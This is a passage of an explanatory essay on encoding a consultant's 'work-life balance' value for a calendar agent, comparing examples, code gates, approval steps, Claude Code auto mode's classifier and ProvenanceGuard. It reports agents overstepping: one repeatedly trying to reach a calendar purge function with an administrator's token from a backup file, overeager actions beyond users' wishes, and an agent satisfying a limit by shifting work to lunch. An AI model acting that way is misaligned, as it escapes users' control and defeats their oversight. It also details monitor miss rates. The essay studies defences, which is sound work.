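Caputo takes that idea from Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who thought that judges should interpret the law in light of the values behind it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin described two tests. The judge first lists principles that might explain the earlier decisions and rejects those that don't *fit* most of the important decisions. From the rest, she chooses the one that shows the law in its *best light*, meaning the one that best justifies it morally. Dworkin used courtesy as an example of a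 value that explains which acts belong together and gets its content from those acts. Customs such as removing a hat can change, or even reverse, while people go on seeing them as ways of being courteous.

An agent could apply the same two tests to the consultant's calendar. Suppose she has confirmed that it was right to decline a call at 19:00 and to accept a dinner with friends at 20:00. "No appointments after 18:00" fails the first test because it would have ruled out the dinner. "No work in the evening" and "nothing with clients after 18:30" both fit her decisions. The second test favours "no work in the evening" because it makes better sense of those decisions as attempts to balance work and private life.

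The second test is also the weak point, because an agent would rely on its own sense of what makes a life balanced, just as Dworkin admitted that judges would have to rely partly on their own sense of what is just. An agent that thinks ambitious people should take evening calls will see her record in a different "best light" from one that doesn't. Examples leave the agent less room to apply its own views, but still some.

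### How many decisions would settle the Thursday call?

An example the consultant has ruled on is better evidence of what she wants than the eight evening calls in her old calendar, because it records which outcome she judged to be right.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that she wants it to decline the Thursday call. She has confirmed decisions about evening calls that resembled this one in every way that matters to her, and each confirmation has a 10% chance of misrepresenting her real view. With the same costs as in the earlier calculation, the agent should ask her whenever this probability is between 0.2 and 0.93.

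| Confirmed decisions | Probability that she wants to decline | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Ask |
| One acceptance | 0.10 | Accept |
| One refusal | 0.90 | Ask |
| Two refusals | 0.99 | Decline |

One or two good examples are therefore enough. A refusal needs more support because wrongly turning the client away does three times as much harm as wrongly accepting.

It is hard to justify assuming that the earlier calls resembled this one in every way that matters. Suppose exactly one of 20 features makes her willing to take an evening call, such as a client about to travel or a call under half an hour, and the agent doesn't know which. A well-chosen example can at best halve the possibilities, so she would need at least five examples to identify the feature. If any combination of features could matter, examples have the same problem as a complete list of rules.

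The consultant can make each example more informative by changing one fact at a time. Researchers at the University of Washington, whose work Caputo discusses, build collections of cases by varying a feature that experts consider important, such as a person's age, and asking people to judge the new versions. She might write that she would decline a routine client call at 18:30 but accept the same call if the client were flying out the next morning. This pair shows the agent that the client's availability matters, which ten unrelated refusals might not.

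### When precedent misleads

An agent can give an example too much weight, or the wrong kind of weight. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests for refunds and insurance payments. They gave the model a written policy, a new request and three past cases, then changed the recorded outcomes of the past cases while keeping the policy and the request the same.

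The researchers chose close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. The main test used 65 requests under nine policies based on real ones, and the past cases were near-copies of each request. When the recorded outcomes changed from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. Claude Haiku 5.5, which they tested only on invented policies, shifted by 30.9 points.

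In one example, a customer who had played a game for three hours wanted a refund because an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. The three past cases involved the same complaint, but each also had another problem, such as a ban for cheating or 120 hours of play. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when those cases were marked "deny" and in all six when they were marked "approve".

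Some of this influence is desirable, because past decisions are supposed to settle close calls. The influence also seems to depend on how similar the past cases are to the request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the outcomes of past cases moved approval by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request, but by 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

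A past decision can mislead the agent when the recorded outcome is wrong or had a reason that doesn't apply to the new case. Suppose the consultant declined three calls at 18:30 because her son was ill that week. If the agent recorded only the calls and the refusals, it may decline Thursday's call as well, although her son has recovered. If the agent also stores its own decisions as precedents, one mistaken acceptance makes the next more likely, and after a month it has a consistent record of doing what she didn't want. The agent should therefore use only decisions that she has confirmed, and store her reason with each.

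Yao and colleagues also found that, with the recorded outcomes removed from past cases, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often when the facts of those cases supported approval than when they supported denial. They suggest that the request looks weaker next to strong cases. The effect was about the same size for requests that human reviewers would have approved and for those they would have denied, so it didn't simply correct errors. By the same logic, if the consultant gives her agent three examples of short, urgent calls that she was glad to take, the agent may decline an ordinary call that she would also have taken.

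These experiments concern refunds under written policies, and the researchers picked requests on which the model wavered. A calendar agent may react less strongly when its instructions are clear. The consultant could check this by testing the agent again on a copy of her calendar, with the outcomes reversed for the three calls she declined when her son was ill. If its answer about Thursday's call usually changes too, it is copying irrelevant outcomes.

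## Which parts of a value can software enforce?

Clearer wording and well-chosen examples are still text, which the agent can misread or lose. Some of what the consultant wants needs no interpretation. A program can compare a meeting's start time with 18:00 even if the model has lost her instruction about evenings, though it can't determine whether a particular client is worth giving up an evening for.

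In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) distinguishes how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a system enforces it. Hard enforcement uses ordinary code that gives the same result every time, while soft enforcement relies on a model and offers no guarantee. Baracaldo calls the softest kind, writing a rule into a prompt and hoping the model obeys, "Pretty Please" enforcement. Soft enforcement is the best option at present for a fuzzy aim, such as stopping a chatbot from flattering its users, but using it for a precise rule gives up a guarantee that hard enforcement could have provided.

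The consultant's principle contains both kinds of material:

| Part of the value | What a program can compare | Form of enforcement | What the program can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work events after 18:00 | Start time, end time and calendar | Calendar constraint | Whether dinner with a client is work |
| At most 45 hours a week | Hours already booked plus the new event | Calendar constraint | Hours she works without booking them |
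| Family events stay in place | Which calendar holds the event | Permission | That someone saved the school play in the work calendar |
| Evening calls only for a good reason | Whether the call is in the evening | Approval step | Whether this client is a good reason |

If she switched on all of these limits and also blocked calls that clash with family events, the software would block the Thursday call, the Friday review and the call during the school play. It can enforce any reading of the value, but she has to choose which one.

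*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates that code could enforce 74% of the policy requirements in three benchmarks, which give agents precise rules for jobs such as airline customer service. Simple checks were enough for 95% of these enforceable requirements. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks in code removed a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent gets a clear error message and tries something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

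The 74% applies to policies that somebody had already made precise. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". "Respect my work-life balance" is also a general goal until the consultant splits it into specific requirements.

### Limits that hold when the model forgets

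A permission is the simplest kind of limit. The consultant can keep family events in a separate calendar that her agent's account can read but not change. The agent can then see the school play but can't delete it, whatever its context window contains. The restriction should cover every kind of change, because an agent that is only barred from deleting the play could still reschedule it.

A constraint needs a gate, a small program between the model and the calendar. When the agent tries to accept the Thursday call, the gate reads the event's times, adds its length to the hours already booked, and either passes the request on or returns an error. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into such gates. Its gate runs in microseconds without calling a model. It uses only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a call accepted by claiming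 that the consultant has agreed.

A gate can also check the order of actions. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and the system allows a new call only if the sequence including that call fits the policy. With such a policy, the consultant could require her agent to read the family calendar before it accepts anything.

The third kind of limit is an approval step, which makes the software wait for the user. Claude Code does this with "ask" rules. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an action that matches an "ask" rule waits for an answer even in a mode that approves most actions automatically. Such a rule on deleting emails would have protected Summer Yue's inbox even after her instruction to wait had dropped out of the agent's context.

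All of these limits fail if the agent can get around them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with a gate. In one run, an agent tried to reach a function that purges a calendar, and the gate denied it seven times. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Such attempts were rare. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents with a neutral file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. A user might therefore go months without seeing the gate block anything, but one purge could delete a year of appointments. The gate also has to be the only way into the calendar. At PocketOS, a stray token gave the agent access to the production database.

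### Turning a preference into a constraint

Most users can't write a gate themselves, so a model has to translate their words into code. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, a scheduling system called MeetMate built to turn typed requests into constraints.

Researchers first asked 64 employees of a technology company to record what they wanted whenever they scheduled a meeting. Of the 211 preferences recorded, 54% concerned the day or time, which a program can check easily. Others depended on information that wasn't in any calendar, such as when someone had to collect a child.

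MeetMate handles a request such as "not before 11" in several steps. A language model decides what the user wants changed and gives the new preference a priority, which is higher for "I need" than for "if possible". A second prompt asks whether the system has the data to check that preference. It should turn down a request for a sunny day, for example, because MeetMate has no weather data. If the data exist, the model writes a short Python function *f* that returns 1 for times that satisfy the preference and 0 for all others. The program then scores every possible time *t*:

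score(*t*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*t*)

The weights *w* follow the priorities, and the program suggests the times with the highest scores.

This makes a preference exact, but other preferences can still outweigh it. Suppose the consultant's list is "the client can attend" (weight 4), "ends by 18:00" (weight 2) and "before Friday" (weight 1), and the client is free only on Thursday at 18:30. That slot scores 4 + 1 = 5, while Wednesday at 10:00 scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the program suggests Thursday evening. To protect her evenings, it would have to remove every slot after 18:00 before scoring the rest. MeetMate could be this flexible because a person had to accept each suggestion.

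The best version of the code writer, based on GPT-4, wrote functions that found about 94% of all acceptable times. Of the times they marked as acceptable, about 95% were. The step that decides whether a preference can be coded was right in only about 80% of cases. This step matters more for a value such as "respect my work-life balance", because the correct decision is that no function can check it as it stands.

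Ten people then tried the system, and Lawless and colleagues counted 14 errors by the language model. In one, the function for "after 11am" accepted only meetings before 11. In another, the model treated any meeting that ended after noon as an afternoon meeting, although the user meant one that started after 13:00. The model also reversed the comparison in a request for a meeting within 24 hours. Participants couldn't see the code, and the one who made this request invented a different explanation for the strange suggestions.

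The consultant would soon notice a gate that blocked all her daytime meetings, but she might miss a smaller mistake. In Python, the test `start.hour > 18` looks like a ban on evening calls, but a call at 18:30 has an hour value of 18, so the test lets it through. She could catch this by running the rule on a few requests she has already decided, including the Thursday call.

The models in that study are old, and current ones write much better code, so later work has moved on to checking the translation. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) had models write programs for a general-purpose constraint solver, with calendar scheduling as one of the tasks. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes one way this can go wrong, in which the model works out the answer in prose before it writes any code. The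 program may then only repeat that answer, so the solver adds no independent check.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two checks on rules that a model has translated into Datalog, a logic language. *Coverage* means that every requirement in the text has a formal rule, and *faithfulness* means that the text justifies every formal rule. If either check fails, the translation may be wrong or the original text may be ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that the text and the formal policy must permit the same actions in every situation. By that standard, no rule can correctly translate the consultant's sentence, because its three readings differ on what is allowed on Thursday. The paper adds that existing systems usually leave the translation to a model and don't validate the result.

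Even a perfect rule needs someone to label the facts it applies to. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code before use, but a language model still fills in the code's inputs while the agent runs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) also leaves labels such as "private" to be assigned at run time. If a model has to decide whether dinner with a client is "work", the guarantee covers only what happens after that decision. The consultant can avoid some of these decisions by basing rules on properties that need no judgement, such as which calendar an event is in.

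### Why people approve almost everything

Approval steps avoid the translation problem because the user looks at the actual case, but they work only if she pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It attributes this to *approval fatigue*, where people who face many prompts stop reading them closely.

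Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts may have concerned harmless commands, but the paper also reports an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

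The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the consultant might give more thought to one proposed schedule on Monday morning than to 40 separate questions over the month, although users may reject more plans simply because plans contain more to object to.

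### Auto mode: a model screens the actions

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which another model takes over most approvals. Read-only actions go ahead without review, as do file edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

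Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. For the third set, the company generated attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

| Measure | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
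| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A false alarm does little harm, because Claude receives the refusal as a tool result and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved and missed 6 that they rejected. Auto mode and the testers both let through about 110 others.

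Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

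Vague instructions are therefore a weak point for the screening model as well as the agent. Anthropic's first announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

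A screening model of this kind could help the consultant by blocking some of her agent's mistakes. Auto mode's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. By the same logic, "respect my work-life balance" wouldn't authorise cancelling every meeting before nine. But auto mode mainly targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Accepting one call at 18:30 is an ordinary use of a calendar, so a classifier designed to detect damage would be unlikely to stop it.

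### Tracing an action back to the request

She and colleagues check whether anything in the agent's context justifies an action, whether or not it looks dangerous. They borrow the idea from *provenance analysis*, which tracks where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts every tool call that would change something and puts it through three stages:

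1. **Tool.** A model checks that the tool suits the step the agent says it is working on. Sending money fails if the user asked to request money.
2. **Parameters.** Each value that should come from the context must be traceable to something there. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user wrote that she owed two months' rent at $850. The program exempts text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
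3. **Interpretation.** A model lists the actions that the context would support, without seeing the one the agent proposed. If it finds more than one, the program blocks the call so that the agent can ask the user.

Hiding the proposed action in the third stage keeps the model from simply finding reasons to support it.

Suppose the consultant says "deal with the client's invitation" and the agent proposes to accept the Thursday call. The proposal passes the first two stages because the calendar tool fits the job and the event comes from a real invitation. ProvenanceGuard stops it at the third because the context also supports declining or suggesting another time. If she has also written "decline client calls after 18:00", and the program can read that rule, declining is the only option left and the agent can do it without asking. A precise rule can therefore reduce interruptions as well as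 prevent unwanted calls.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on recorded agent runs. They took requests with missing information from Agent-SafetyBench, ran an agent on them, and labelled 148 runs as misaligned and 34 as aligned. WorkBench, a set of office tasks with known correct actions, supplied 62 misaligned and 326 successful runs. They compared ProvenanceGuard with a single general question about whether the action was misaligned, and with a single prompt that explained the provenance checks.

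| | General question | One provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The large improvement on Agent-SafetyBench shows that the method detects missing information well. On WorkBench, where agents made a wider range of mistakes, it missed nearly one in five misaligned runs. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed more misaligned runs than the general question did, but it interrupted far fewer successful ones.

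The increase in false alarms from 10.9% to 14.5% isn't statistically significant, but with only 34 aligned runs, the test could easily have missed a real increase. The 13.0% figure is harder to interpret because some of those successful agents may have correctly guessed what an unclear request meant, and the program's objection may have been justified.

When most actions are fine, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most interruptions unnecessary. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 runs are misaligned and the WorkBench rates apply. ProvenanceGuard would catch about 4 of the 5 and interrupt about 12 of the other 95, so three in four interruptions would concern work that was going well. That could bring back approval fatigue. The general question would do worse, with about 3 correct interruptions and 30 unnecessary ones.

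ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the general question. A check took 2.9 seconds with one fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware. That is slow for a coding agent but hardly matters for a calendar. The program also accepts the agent's stated plan without checking it. If the agent has wrongly decided that its job is to fill the consultant's week, each booking can still trace back to that plan.

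### When the limit replaces the value

Software can easily enforce a limit because a limit leaves out most of the value. Suppose clients ask a consultant for five evening hours a week, and a gate blocks all bookings after 18:00. The agent offers the clients the next free hour instead, which is 12:30 every day. The consultant keeps all five evenings free but loses the lunch break each day, and an audit of the "evenings off" reading still gives the agent 100%.

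She could block lunch as well, but then the agent might offer 07:30. Each limit on *when* she works pushes the same work into another part of the day. A limit on *how much* she works is harder to get around, because moving a call doesn't shorten it. But replacing a call with an hour of email that isn't on her calendar would satisfy the limit without giving her any rest.

Limits can also fail by being too strict. *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer without judgement carries out a policy's defects exactly as written. *Roles with Rails* (2026) includes a scheduling prompt that instructs a model to treat every preference as a hard constraint, so a request to avoid Tuesday rules out the whole day even if no other day works. People's own rules tend to be looser. One participant in Lawless and colleagues' study wanted a break after two hours of consecutive meetings, but would skip it if the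 rest of the day was free or if one of the meetings only required listening.

The best reply to this objection is that a limit can guarantee a minimum without capturing the whole value. The consultant could have the calendar block work after 20:00 or beyond 50 hours a week, require her approval for calls between 18:00 and 20:00, and leave everything else to the agent's judgement. *Sapien* policies can similarly combine exact rules with conditions in ordinary language that a separate model evaluates. Baracaldo also considers combining hard and soft enforcement suitable in some cases.

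The floor should cover only cases in which she would almost never want an exception. The earlier harm ratings were 30 for losing a call she wanted and 10 for accepting one she didn't. If *q* is the share of blocked calls that she would have wanted, a hard block causes an average harm of 30*q* per call. If the agent, without the block, would never decline a wanted call but would accept one in ten unwanted calls, its average harm is 0.1 × 10 × (1 − *q*), or 1 − *q*. The two harms are equal when *q* is 1/31, so the block is better only if she would want fewer than about 3% of the calls it stops.

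That threshold assumes the agent still has her principle in its context. If it has lost the principle and accepts every call, the loss from its errors is 10(1 − *q*), and the block is better when *q* is below 25%. Hard limits are therefore most valuable where the agent is most likely to lose the principle, such as late in a long session. At 18:30, when by the earlier estimate she would want 56% of the calls, a block does more harm than good whether or not the agent still has the principle.

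A mistaken block also matters less if the user can override it. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies", actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The consultant's limits could work the same way, so that the agent can't book a call at 21:00 but she can.

The enforced limits keep the worst weeks out of the consultant's calendar, but they don't protect her lunch hours. Within those limits, she still depends on the agent to understand why she wanted them. The agent may also start to treat whatever the software allows as acceptable. Hong and colleagues' results don't settle whether that happens, because their guardrails enforce requirements that code can check. To protect her lunch hours, she still needs to include the principle and her reason for it in the agent's context, and occasionally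 check what the agent booked at 12:30.
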